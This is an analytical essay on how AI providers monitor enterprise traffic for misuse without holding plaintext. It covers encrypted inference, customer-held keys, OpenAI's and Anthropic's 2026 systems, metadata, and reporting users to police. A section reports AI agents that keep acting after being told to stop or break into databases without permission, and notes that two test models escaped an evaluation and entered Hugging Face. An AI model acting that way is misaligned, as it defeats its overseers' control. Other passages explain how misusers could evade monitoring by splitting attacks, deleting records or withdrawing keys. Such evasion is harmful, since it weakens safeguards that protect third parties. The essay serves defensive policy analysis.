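Even on the most favourable figure, encryption makes an eight-billion-parameter model about ten thousand times slower. At 97 seconds per token, a short paragraph of 100 tokens would take two hours and 40 minutes. Frontier models would take longer still, because they are far larger and often generate thousands of tokens before they answer. Even at the smaller model's speed, 10,000 tokens would take eleven days. Encryption also requires more memory. Yu and colleagues need hundreds of gigabytes for the parameters of a model that normally fits in 16.

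*CipherGenome* (2026) reports a much smaller slowdown for a model that analyses genetic sequences. The model processed 1,024 tokens in 5.03 seconds, against 1.33 seconds without encryption. But the user's side needs a graphics processor, and in a slightly slower configuration the system exchanged 8.94 megabytes per token, or about nine gigabytes for the whole sequence. These requirements may suit two laboratories with a fast connection, but they hardly suit someone using a phone.

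The methods are improving quickly. Yu and colleagues estimate that their method is about 49 and 67 times faster than two recent predecessors when all three run on ordinary processors. A further thousandfold speedup would let Llama-3-8B produce a token in a tenth of a second, which people would tolerate in a chatbot, though by then they would probably be comparing it with much better models.

For now, companies that want to run large models privately use trusted execution environments (TEEs), which cost far less than running the models on encrypted text. The affordable way to keep plaintext off the provider's machines is to run a small model on the user's own device and send only a small encrypted input to the provider's filter. But then the provider again can't be sure that the filter and the model receive the same text, because the user controls both the device and what it sends.

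## Who holds the decryption keys

Homomorphic encryption usually leaves the only key with the user, so nobody else can read a filter's result. Two 2026 systems from OpenAI and Anthropic can instead give a business customer control of the key. The providers' software still processes plaintext, so it is fast enough for large models, and it can compare requests made weeks apart. When it finds something suspicious, the customer's staff investigate.

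An alert is only a sign that something may be wrong. Somebody has to decrypt the conversation and read it to find out, and whoever controls the key can usually prevent that.

| Who holds the key | Who can read the content | Who can investigate an alert | Who can block an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The provider's software and authorised staff | The provider | The provider |
| Business customer | The customer, and the provider's software while the customer allows it | The customer, or the provider if the customer shares the content | The customer |
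| Individual user | The user | The user | The user |
| TEE | Approved software inside the TEE | That software, unless its code lets a person see the text | The company that writes the code |
| Several parties, each with a part of the key | Enough of the parties acting together | The same parties, acting together | Any party whose part is indispensable |

With the two-part key from the last section, either party can block an investigation. Cryptographers can also divide a key among three parties so that any two can open the content. No single party could then block an investigation, but any two could secretly cooperate to read everything.

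### What control of the key means

OpenAI offers customer-controlled keys through a general product called Enterprise Key Management. The customer creates a master key, usually in a cloud key management service such as Amazon's or Google's. OpenAI says this key never enters its own systems.

OpenAI's systems generate a separate data key and use it to encrypt the customer's text. They send the data key to the customer's key service, which encrypts it with the master key. OpenAI then stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted text. To read the text, its systems send the encrypted data key back to the customer's key service, which decrypts and returns it.

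The customer can therefore turn off OpenAI's access to the text, but OpenAI's software can read it whenever access is on. The customer can also see each request to its key service. These records show when OpenAI's systems asked for a data key, but not what they read with it. OpenAI keeps decrypted data keys in memory for about an hour to avoid requesting them every time, so it tells customers to expect far fewer key requests than messages.

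If the customer withdraws the master key, access typically ends within an hour. OpenAI can then neither decrypt the old data nor encrypt anything new, and the customer's workspace stops working. A new key doesn't restore the old data. OpenAI describes the data as effectively "shredded" and advises customers to test withdrawal only in a workspace they are willing to lose.

The ability to withdraw a key protects a customer that is in a dispute with OpenAI or suspects a break-in there. It would also let a dishonest customer destroy evidence by making the records unreadable within about an hour of learning of an investigation. Enterprise Key Management is a separate product from the new monitoring systems, which may handle withdrawal differently. But the problem is hard to avoid entirely, because a customer that can't withdraw a key doesn't really control it.

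### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed on 19 August 2026, reviews content that stays on the customer's infrastructure or that OpenAI stores under keys the customer controls. OpenAI was still developing the second option at the time.

In both versions, OpenAI wants its software to detect people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagrees with the decision can check its own records and share the relevant content with OpenAI in an appeal.

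CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports that Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, compared the two companies in August. He said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position. Gogia thinks zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer without reducing it.

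He thought the design was feasible and that verifying it would be the hard part. Any update could change what OpenAI's software sends out. Tetali, who leads the team that builds OpenAI's privacy infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges for such designs. Private Inference, the sealed-hardware system OpenAI is testing, could eventually provide some proof.

OpenAI's developer documentation now describes two arrangements that use Private Safety Processing. "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" requires the customer to set up its own storage. "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. OpenAI can notify a customer in writing and then move it to Private Retention by making a model ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR).

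OpenAI does not promise customer-controlled keys where it defines Private Retention in this documentation, though the name sounds like the version in the August preview that had them. It describes the logs as encrypted without saying who holds the keys, and refers readers to an appendix of its technical white paper for details. A bank that must hold its own keys therefore can't conclude from the name that Private Retention qualifies.

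The rule on staff access raises the same doubt. OpenAI excludes these logs from human review "unless required by applicable law". To comply with a court order for a customer's records, for example, OpenAI would need to decrypt the logs. It might be unable to if the customer held the only master key and withdrew it. The exception makes most sense if OpenAI can open the logs itself, or if it could use the access its software has while the customer's key is active. In either case, Private Retention depends partly on a rule about what staff may do.

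The logs may also be incomplete. For one service under the same Private Retention policy as its main developer interface, OpenAI states that it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests. The intruder with the stolen login makes requests that look routine, so most of them would be kept only if they were sampled. If the intruder sent 40 requests and OpenAI kept one in ten, about four would be left to compare.

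Under a third arrangement, which OpenAI calls Safety Retention, the company can withdraw a customer's zero-retention terms when it is investigating or trying to prevent a severe risk.

| Arrangement | Where the content is stored | When OpenAI's staff may read text |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | If the customer shares it |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages | If the law requires it, or the customer shares it |
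| Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if its classifiers flag the content | If the classifiers flag a possible violation |

Private Retention also has the exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires OpenAI to report. The customer's key can't prevent the scan for these images, because OpenAI's systems have to handle an image in readable form to process the request.

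### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. The system lets customers comply with the 30-day rule without leaving their data with Anthropic. The company consulted a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks. The group's president, Scott DePasquale, said in a statement quoted by Help Net Security that eight members had worked out who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when, if ever, a person may look.

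The customer provides storage in its own cloud account and sets the encryption keys and access rules. When an employee sends a request to Claude, the system writes an encrypted record to that storage and deletes its temporary copies. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that a record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning.

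Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company also operates the safeguards and the data stays within its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. For these two services, Anthropic's *API and data retention* names the cloud company, not Anthropic, as the data processor, which is the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf.

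If a scan finds a worrying pattern, the software creates a "Safety Case". According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, it contains the categories of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts. The case contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can load it into the software they already use for other alerts, and they have seven calendar days to review the case and respond.

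Accounts differ on what the team can read. Abdullahi writes that the team reviews the flagged transcripts. Exame, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly. Both could be true if the team uses the identification numbers to find the same conversations in the company's other records, which would require the company to keep such records.

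If the protected format works as Exame describes, neither Anthropic nor the customer can read the stored records alone, because reading them requires both Anthropic's software and the customer's key. This resembles a split key, but the customer can still block an investigation by withdrawing its key or deleting the records.

In September, Anthropic wrote that flags "go directly to the customer", but Turow told Metz that Anthropic also gets an alert, without access to the related data. Abdullahi writes that Anthropic receives monitoring metadata and the customer's report on the case. Anthropic already kept classifier results under its previous zero-retention agreements. From the alert and the report, Anthropic learns that the software has found a possible problem and how the customer explains it, but it has no conversation to check the explanation against.

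Customers should also check which protections they have turned on. In the September announcement, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a company could presumably store its own data and still allow Anthropic's staff to review flagged conversations.

On Anthropic's own platform, the beta covers requests through the Messages API, the main connection for other companies' software. It doesn't cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions in Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers, so customers can't assume that Anthropic keeps no copy of this data. OpenAI's zero-retention terms have similar exclusions, including its agents service. This is awkward because both companies justify monitoring over time partly by the risks of long agent tasks. However, customers can also run their own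 agents through the covered connections.

### The stolen login in both systems

Suppose an intruder steals an employee's login, and her employer uses Private Safety Processing. The intruder spends several weeks working on a break-in at another firm, and the software connects the sessions. OpenAI learns that someone on the employer's account may be preparing a serious cyberattack. The employer receives the full alert and can compare it with its login records, ask the employee whether she was working at three in the morning, and reset her password.

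OpenAI can do none of this if it sees only a category and a severity. The signal might look the same if the employee were the attacker, or if the other firm had hired her to test its security. Suspending the account immediately would stop the attack but lock out an innocent customer. If OpenAI waited for the employer to investigate, the intruder could continue the attack.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, records of the intruder's requests would stay in the employer's cloud storage until a scan connected them. Anthropic designed the scans to look for stolen credentials, among other things, so the Safety Case might already point to the right explanation. The employer would then have a week to respond, during which an intruder who works one session every three days could fit in two more.

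"Occasional" scans could easily miss a fast attack until it was over. Anthropic's September threat report described an attacker who took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Filters still check each request as it arrives, but an attacker who splits up the work can get past them.

It also matters how many days of records each scan compares. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not disclosed this. If each scan compares only a few days, most of the 30 days of records are of little use against a slow intruder.

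The employer has to make sure that the stolen login can't open the alerts, since an intruder who reads them knows when to stop.

Neither system alerts the firm under attack. The employer might reset the password and close the case without ever telling that firm, especially if it fears being sued. A provider with access to the conversations could identify the target and warn them, but one that receives only a category and a severity has to rely on the employer to do so.

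### Agents that exceed their instructions

Both systems also look for AI agents that go beyond what their users asked for, even when no person intends harm. OpenAI's example is an agent that keeps acting after the user tells it to stop. Help Net Security describes agents that exploit a software flaw to get into an internal database without permission.

A filter that checks one action at a time can easily miss an agent that keeps acting after its permission is withdrawn. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old files and later tells it to stop because some are still needed. If the agent carries on, each deletion still matches the original request. To detect that the agent no longer has permission, the software has to compare the deletions with the later instruction.

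The customer is usually the best judge of such an alert. It knows what it asked for, can cut off the agent's access, and has little reason to hide the problem from itself. But the software may have trouble identifying what the customer allowed. For example, a manager may have approved a deletion by telephone, which the stored conversation would not show. SealCall, the encrypted auditor from the last section, had the same problem.

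The provider needs to hear about runaway agents as well, because the fault may lie in its model and affect other customers. Even without reading any conversations, the provider would have good reason to suspect a new model if alerts about agents ignoring an instruction to stop doubled in the week after its release. Finding the cause would probably take transcripts, which the provider could get only from customers willing to share them.

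Neither system is designed to cover a provider's tests of its own unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI's preview came after two such models escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Private Safety Processing monitors customers' traffic, so it would not have caught the two models.

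### When the customer is the misuser

The main weakness of both systems is that the customer who reviews an alert may be the one misusing the model. Instead of stealing a login, an intruder could set up a company and get its own account. Both providers limit these arrangements to eligible customers, which should keep out some criminals. But a company can pass the checks and misuse the model later, and the attacker could also be the head of security at a respectable firm.

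Suppose a provider has 10,000 business customers. Intruders are using stolen logins at ten of them, and another ten are themselves using the model for serious attacks. The software flags nine of the ten customers in each group and mistakenly flags one in a hundred of the other 9,980. That makes 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones.

The honest customers clear the 100 false alarms and confirm the nine stolen logins. The nine dishonest customers also report false alarms, perhaps claiming that they were testing their own security. The provider has about 109 reports of false alarms, nine of which are lies, and it can't read any of the conversations. On an ordinary service, its staff could read the conversations in all 118 cases.

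Customer review is most useful against outsiders, runaway agents and employees whose misconduct the company wants to stop, but it is nearly useless if the company approves of the misuse.

The provider can still act on the signal alone, perhaps by suspending the account or restricting it to a weaker model. OpenAI reserves the right to make enforcement decisions on that basis. Filters that run during each request can also keep blocking the most obviously dangerous answers, whoever the customer is.

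Repeated alerts are stronger evidence than a single one, but they can mislead. A firm that legitimately tests other companies' security might trigger the same alert every month because its work looks like an attack. The provider could check the customer's line of business and whether the customer has passed a verification programme for such work, or ask to see the flagged conversations. An innocent customer facing suspension has a strong reason to agree, so a refusal is somewhat suspicious, but a law firm may refuse because the conversations contain a client's secrets.

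OpenAI can use Safety Retention to get evidence itself, but it would first have to notify the customer in writing, so a dishonest customer would know when to stop or switch providers. Safety Retention covers content that the classifiers flag once the new terms apply, so it wouldn't give OpenAI access to older conversations in the customer's own storage, which may contain most of the evidence.

A dishonest customer could also delete the stored records or withdraw the key before a scan. Neither OpenAI in its August preview nor Anthropic in its September announcement explained what would happen then. A provider could require complete, readable records as a condition of access to the model. Its software would detect a failed scan, and the provider could compare the number of requests it had handled with the number of records stored. The customer could still destroy the evidence, but it would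 lose access to the model and draw attention to itself.

### People without a security team

Neither system covers personal accounts. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's data settings for its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans have not changed. Anthropic still stores consumers' conversations under its ordinary terms. The man with the plan for Friday is therefore still monitored as usual when he uses a standard personal account with either company.

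If he used his employer's account, the new systems might still miss him. In its announcement, Anthropic names only attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials as misuse, so the scans may not look for a planned assault on one person. If the software flagged his message, the alert would go to his employer, which might know him and be able to intervene. But monitoring broad enough to catch him could also reveal other employees' private troubles to their employers.

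### What would show that these systems work

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how much misuse its new system catches or how often it raises false alarms. The Indian Express said in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false alarms. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated Anthropic's system before the public beta, but customers have mostly praised their control over the data. Wells Fargo's security chief was pleased that the bank kept its logs and keys while Anthropic ran the detection. This is good evidence that the system meets the bank's privacy requirements, but not that it catches intruders.

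Anthropic has reported catching several attacks on customers only by comparing many requests over time. This offers some indirect support for the new scans, which rely on the same idea. In those cases, however, Anthropic held the data and its own staff could investigate. The new system depends on thousands of different security teams reading their alerts and responding properly.

Anthropic could measure part of this without reading any prompts. Customers report back on each Safety Case, so Anthropic could publish how many cases the software opened, how many the customers confirmed, and how long they took to answer. Those figures would not reveal undetected attacks or dishonest reports.

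Customers could test for undetected attacks, with the provider's permission. A company could hire a security firm to act as the intruder, using one employee's login to make small, ordinary-looking requests over several weeks, and see whether an alert arrived and how soon. If several companies ran the same test, their combined results could be used to estimate how often the system catches a slow intruder. To test the response to a dishonest customer, an outside evaluator would have to open an account, trigger alerts and deny any wrongdoing.

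## User reports, metadata and checks on the device

OpenAI's and Anthropic's business systems still depend on the provider's software reading plaintext at some point. Encrypted messaging services such as WhatsApp have fought abuse for years without that access. Some of their methods might help an AI provider that cannot read its users' chats.

*Content Moderation for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Mayer, 2019) lists ways a messaging service could still moderate content it cannot read. Mayer wrote it days after American, British and Australian officials asked Facebook to pause its encryption plans. NCMEC, the American centre that collects reports of child abuse material, had estimated that encryption would eliminate 70% of Facebook's reports, or 12 million.

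Mayer listed five methods. Users can report messages they receive. The app can recognise content that someone has already labelled as harmful, or run a classifier that looks for new harmful content. The service might also trace a harmful message back through the people who forwarded it, or collect widely shared content without learning who shared it. Mayer treated police access to messages as a separate problem and didn't endorse any of the designs he sketched.

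Tracing helps little in a private chat with a bot, where nobody forwards anything. Collecting popular content might help a little, because jailbreak prompts circulate online. In Mayer's sketch, the service counts how often people share content with the same fingerprint. Once the count passes a threshold, the next phone to share that content sends the service a copy without identifying the phone's owner. But people who paste in a jailbreak usually add their own request, which changes the fingerprint of the whole message.

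### Proving that a reported message is real

A recipient can always show the provider a message, since her phone has the plaintext, but the provider can't tell whether she made it up. Facebook's solution is called message franking.

The sender's phone attaches a commitment to the encrypted message. This is a short string that hides the text but matches only that text. Checking the match requires a one-time key, which travels inside the encrypted part. Facebook's server can read the commitment but not the message. It uses its own secret key to calculate a tag for the commitment, then forwards the message, commitment and tag. The recipient's phone decrypts the message and rejects it if it doesn't match the commitment. If the recipient reports the message, her phone sends Facebook the text, the one-time key and the tag. Facebook checks that the tag is its own and that the text matches the commitment.

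The recipient therefore can't frame someone for a message they never sent, and the sender can't send a message that the recipient can read but not report. Namavari and Ristenpart (2025), in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, note that Facebook's first design had a flaw in its protection against unreportable messages. Franking also reduces the sender's privacy. Scheffler and Mayer describe this as a partial loss of deniability, since the sender can no longer plausibly tell the moderator that someone else wrote the message.

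A genuine message can still mislead if the reporter leaves out what came before it. In Namavari and Ristenpart's example, Bob seems to mock Alice's loss when she omits the message he was answering. In their protocol, the server counts the messages each person has sent and received and includes the counts in its tags. A moderator can then see the order of the reported messages and how many are missing.

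### What messaging companies find useful

In *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) surveyed online services about how they detect abuse. She contacted 58 people and analysed answers from 13, who represented 11 companies and organisations, including WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Instagram. All 13 services took reports of abuse. Nine scanned content automatically, and nine used metadata, which is information about a message or account rather than what the message says.

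She asked which of these three methods each service found most useful for 12 kinds of abuse. The table shows how many respondents chose each method for nine of those kinds. The other respondents didn't know or gave no preference.

| Type of abuse | Automated scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse images | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Other child sexual exploitation, such as grooming | 3 | 2 | 3 |
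| Harassment and threats | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Bots | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |

User reports came first in nine of the 12 categories. Pfefferkorn concludes that encryption would seriously hurt the detection of child abuse images but might hurt detection much less in other categories.

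The sample is small and leans towards companies where she had contacts, and the survey didn't define "most useful". Some of the services didn't scan content, so they had little reason to rank scanning highly. But among the nine that did scan, user reports still came first in seven categories. Reports need sorting, because many are wrong. When Twitter let users in three countries report misinformation, about 10% of the reports were worth acting on.

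### The missing second person

These results don't carry over well to chatbots. User reports work against threats because the person who receives a threat has good reason to report it. The man with the plan for Friday tells only a chatbot, so no other person in the conversation can report him. If the model reported him to the provider, that would be a safety alert, with the same privacy problems as any other. Likewise, a worried friend might report a message about self-harm, but no friend sees a private chat with a bot.

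Sometimes other people see the results of the misuse. Somebody who receives a phishing email can complain, and ten of the 13 services in Pfefferkorn's survey accepted reports from outside. Anthropic's investigation of a Russian influence operation started with an outside tip. But the target of a phishing email rarely knows whether an AI model helped write it, or which one, and a provider without readable logs can't search for the text. Similarly, the firm attacked by the intruder with the stolen login might notice the break-in without ever learning that a chatbot was involved.

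Users can report the model, as Meta allows in Incognito Chat. The provider then has to work out whether the model said what the user claims. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, point out that anyone can fake a screenshot or edit an exported chat, and that a sharing link often shows whatever the provider's server currently holds. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Garcia v. Character Technologies* have already submitted complete chatbot conversations as evidence, and Xing and colleagues note that no cryptographic check guaranteed that the records were genuine.

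They propose giving each question and answer a fingerprint that also covers the fingerprint before it. Changing an early answer would then change every later fingerprint in that conversation. The user's device and the provider's server both sign a final fingerprint that covers the whole account, so neither can rewrite the history alone without being detected. In their prototype, the main operations took a few milliseconds at most, and the security data added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text.

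In a sealed service, the code inside the TEE would have to sign the answers, because the provider's other machines never see them. The key that encrypts the conversation can't prove that an answer is real, because the user's phone also has that key and could encrypt a forgery. Missing context would be a bigger problem than in ordinary messaging. Someone could spend 20 messages coaxing a model into saying something awful and report only the last answer, so the provider would want counters like Namavari and Ristenpart's.

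Even perfectly reliable reports would reveal little about dangerous users. The man and the intruder have no reason to complain about a model that helps them, so a provider that relied on user reports would hear mostly from people the model had refused or upset.

### What metadata can detect

Providers can use metadata without waiting for a user to report something. In Pfefferkorn's survey, all nine services that used metadata looked at internet addresses, account names and how often an account acted. All nine used it against spam and bots, but only one used it to detect self-harm.

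An AI provider may also have payment details, the length and time of each request, and a record of the tools the model calls. Automated misuse often stands out in this data. Hundreds of prompts of nearly the same length within an hour may mean somebody is trying variations of a jailbreak, and 50 new accounts paid for with one card may belong to a single group. The provider can slow these accounts down or ask for identification without reading any conversations.

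Metadata could also help with the stolen login. If an employee's account connects from another country at three in the morning, the provider can ask for a second proof of identity. This detects the stolen login rather than the attack on the other firm, but it would still stop a careless intruder. An intruder who took more care could connect through a computer near the employee's office and keep to working hours. A service that hides internet addresses behind a relay, as Incognito Chat does, loses much of this signal.

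It is much harder to infer from metadata what somebody is trying to do. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested detectors on the tool calls of AI agents. The main dataset contained 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had tampered with what the agent sent to its tools or received from them. One detector was given only the tools the agent had called, the length of each response and a fingerprint of the instructions to each tool. Given one normal and one attacked session, it would rank the attacked one as more suspicious about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same type of detector reached 89% when it could use the content, and the best method reached 97.5%.

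The metadata detector had seemed far better, at about 90%, when the same tasks appeared in both its training data and the test, because it had partly learned to recognise the tasks instead of the attacks. A provider could easily overestimate a metadata detector in the same way when testing it on the provider's own customers.

Zavrak's figures are only a rough guide to misuse by users, because the attackers in this dataset were outsiders tampering with somebody else's agent. In addition, the normal sessions came from eight models and the attacks from only one, so the detectors that used content may have partly learned to recognise that model. But metadata failed because an attacker can replace one file path with another without changing the sequence of tools, and that problem probably applies more widely. The intruder's requests could likewise call the same tools as an honest administrator's.

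### What metadata reveals about everyone else

Metadata can also reveal private facts about people who have done nothing wrong. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, studied routers, which save money by sending some requests to a cheap model and others to an expensive one. Because the choice of model depends on a request's content, a record of those choices contains hints about that content.

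Many companies keep such records even when they have turned off prompt logging. At least six of the 11 systems Chen surveyed can record which model a caller used or requested without storing the text. On OpenRouter, every member of an organisation can see the model, cost and timing of every other member's requests.

In tests on real conversations, one router sent medical requests to the expensive model 31 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. Chen used 20 routing choices per person to separate people who often asked medical questions from people who never did. Given one person from each group, the method would correctly identify the one who often asked medical questions about 71% of the time. With a router that sorts requests by subject, the figure rose to 92%.

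These results are exploratory. The 71% fell short of the 75% target Chen had set in advance, the labels for medical requests failed a reliability check, and 92% is an upper estimate. Still, the guesses used only 20 routing choices, and a colleague who guesses from such data that someone is ill could do harm whether or not the guess is right. Chen also cites Whisper Leak, a study that inferred the topics of AI conversations from the size and timing of encrypted network traffic.

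A provider that promises not to keep content should say how long it keeps everything else. In the version of the logging tool Helicone that companies run themselves, the text of requests and answers expires after three months, but the metadata has no such limit. Detecting a burst of automated requests requires only hours or days of records, so a provider could delete most of the detailed metadata soon afterwards.

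### Apple's plan to scan photos

Client-side scanning checks content on the user's own device before encryption. It often relies on a list of known harmful images, stored as hashes, or short fingerprints. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, but a perceptual hash is designed to stay similar when someone resizes or rotates the picture. In Mayer's sketch, the app carries a compact version of the list, compares each picture with it, and sends the unencrypted message to the provider if it finds a possible match.

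Perceptual hashes sometimes match unrelated pictures. Scheffler and Mayer give error rates from one in a thousand to three in 100 million. WhatsApp users shared an estimated 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. If all of them were harmless, the highest rate would produce about 4.5 million false matches a day and the lowest about 135.

In August 2021, Apple announced that it would scan users' photos for known child abuse images during upload to its iCloud storage. The plan used private set intersection, a protocol that compares two lists and reveals only what they have in common, so Apple would not learn about photos that didn't match. It would learn about matches only once an account had more than a certain number.

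Critics objected that Apple could widen the list without anyone noticing. The list had to be secret, since offenders could otherwise use it to learn which images were safe to share. Users therefore couldn't tell whether it also contained, say, a political cartoon. According to Scheffler and Mayer, civil society groups were especially worried that foreign governments would demand such additions. Apple put the plan on hold within weeks and later dropped it. Pfefferkorn notes that Mayer and a colleague, who had designed a similar system, called their own design dangerous.

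Knodel and colleagues raise the same concern about AI assistants that can read encrypted messages. Even if everyone agrees the assistant is useful, someone could use its access to track and target people.

### Whether published rules would help

Companies could respond by publishing the rules for scanning and letting outsiders verify them. Apple suggested that an auditor could confirm that its list contained only images from child safety groups. Scheffler and Mayer describe further proposals, such as requiring several child safety groups to sign each list and letting the company prove that a particular picture is not on it. The system could also limit the size of the list and eventually notify users whose content it has revealed. Phones could reject any list that lacked the right signatures, much as they use remote attestation to reject unapproved code in a TEE.

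These measures would make secret changes much harder. A company couldn't add a cartoon to the list without persuading or deceiving several other organisations. A government might force the groups in its own country to sign, so the signers would need to be in different countries. Proof that a picture isn't on the list is useful only to someone who already suspects it might be. Research cited in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) shows that an attacker could also hide facial recognition inside a scanning algorithm. Publishing the algorithm might not expose this if the hidden function were buried among millions of numbers set during training.

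Even if the rules were published, a government could still widen the list openly by passing a law that added a new category. The system would then enforce that category with all the required signatures. Scheffler and Mayer warn that even a filter that shows its results only to the user could start reporting to the company after a small change to the app. Publication would at least give people a chance to object before the change took effect, but whether they could stop it would depend on politics.

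A provider could also widen the filters inside a TEE. The risk is greater on a phone, because the scanner might gain access to photos and messages that the user never meant to send.

### A small classifier for AI prompts

A list of hashes would catch known abuse images uploaded to a chatbot, and perhaps jailbreaks copied word for word. Most prompts are new text, so a phone would need a classifier to check them. Mayer suggested a small classifier that rarely misses anything harmful but raises many false alarms. A larger model on the server would then check whatever it flags.

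If the AI model runs in a TEE, a larger classifier can check everything there, so a second one on the phone adds little. A phone classifier is more useful when the AI model also runs on the phone, since the provider then has no server on which to check anything.

A small classifier would have a good chance of catching the man's message, which states his plan openly. To catch the intruder, a classifier on the device could compare weeks of saved chats without sending any of them to the provider. But the intruder would be using their own computer, so they could delete the history, alter the app or connect to the service without it.

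Users could also disguise their prompts. Scheffler and Mayer point out that two people who cooperate can always defeat scanning by encrypting their messages before the app sees them. A chatbot user doesn't need a willing partner, because a large model can often read a simple code that a small classifier can't.

False alarms would be common. In the studies that Scheffler and Mayer reviewed, machine-learning filters typically flagged between 1% and 10% of harmless content. Even at 1%, someone who sends 20 harmless prompts a day would trigger about 73 false alarms a year.

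These alarms are no more than a nuisance if the user alone sees them. Apple's filter for nude pictures in children's messages, for example, keeps its result on the device. But a private warning, like a refusal in Incognito Chat, achieves nothing if the user ignores it.

If the phone sent flagged messages to the provider, as in Mayer's design, the provider would receive about 73 private messages a year from an innocent person. The phone could instead send only a category and a severity, as in OpenAI's system for businesses. But the man has no security team to investigate the alert, so the provider could check it only by asking him.

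## Reporting users to the authorities

On an ordinary consumer service, an employee of the provider can read a user's chat without asking the user, decide that a threat in it looks real and tell the police. A provider that can't read its users' chats can't do this.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the company's procedure. Software first flags a chat using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hashes of known harmful files. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, act against the account or refer the case for deeper investigation. If the chat indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the current criteria, a user can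 meet this threshold without stating a target, a means and a time, and the man has already given two of the three.

Most cases end sooner. OpenAI says that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between the company and the user.

Anthropic appears to have published less about its procedure, and its policy gives it more discretion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* quotes the privacy policy in force since 10 September 2026, which lets Anthropic disclose a user's data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. The quoted wording doesn't require the harm to be imminent. According to the critical LessWrong post *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, the version that took effect in July also allowed disclosure to comply with the law, address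 fraud or other illegal activity, and enforce Anthropic's terms.

Anthropic has a narrower rule for requests from the police. It normally expects a valid legal demand, such as a warrant, but makes an exception if it believes disclosure is necessary to prevent an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury.

### A duty and a permission

US federal law treats child abuse images differently from threats of violence. A provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to NCMEC, which reviews the report and sends it to the police, as OpenAI explains. Congress specified in the same statute that providers don't have to monitor users or search for such material, but OpenAI and Anthropic both choose to search for it.

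Providers have no equivalent federal duty to report a user who describes a planned assault. The Stored Communications Act, the main federal law on when online services may hand over users' messages, makes disclosure optional in emergencies. A provider may give messages to the authorities without a warrant if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires it.

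Neither rule therefore requires a company to build a service whose conversations it can read. If Meta never learns that a user has uploaded an abusive image to a sealed service, it has nothing to report, and a company with no text to disclose cannot use the emergency exception.

### Tumbler Ridge, Strasbourg and Florida

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a Canadian teenager. *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that she had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated the case, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police. OpenAI banned her account but told nobody, because it saw no credible or imminent planning.

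Police say she killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. She then killed a teaching assistant and five children at a nearby school before shooting herself. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* gives the children's ages as 12 to 13.

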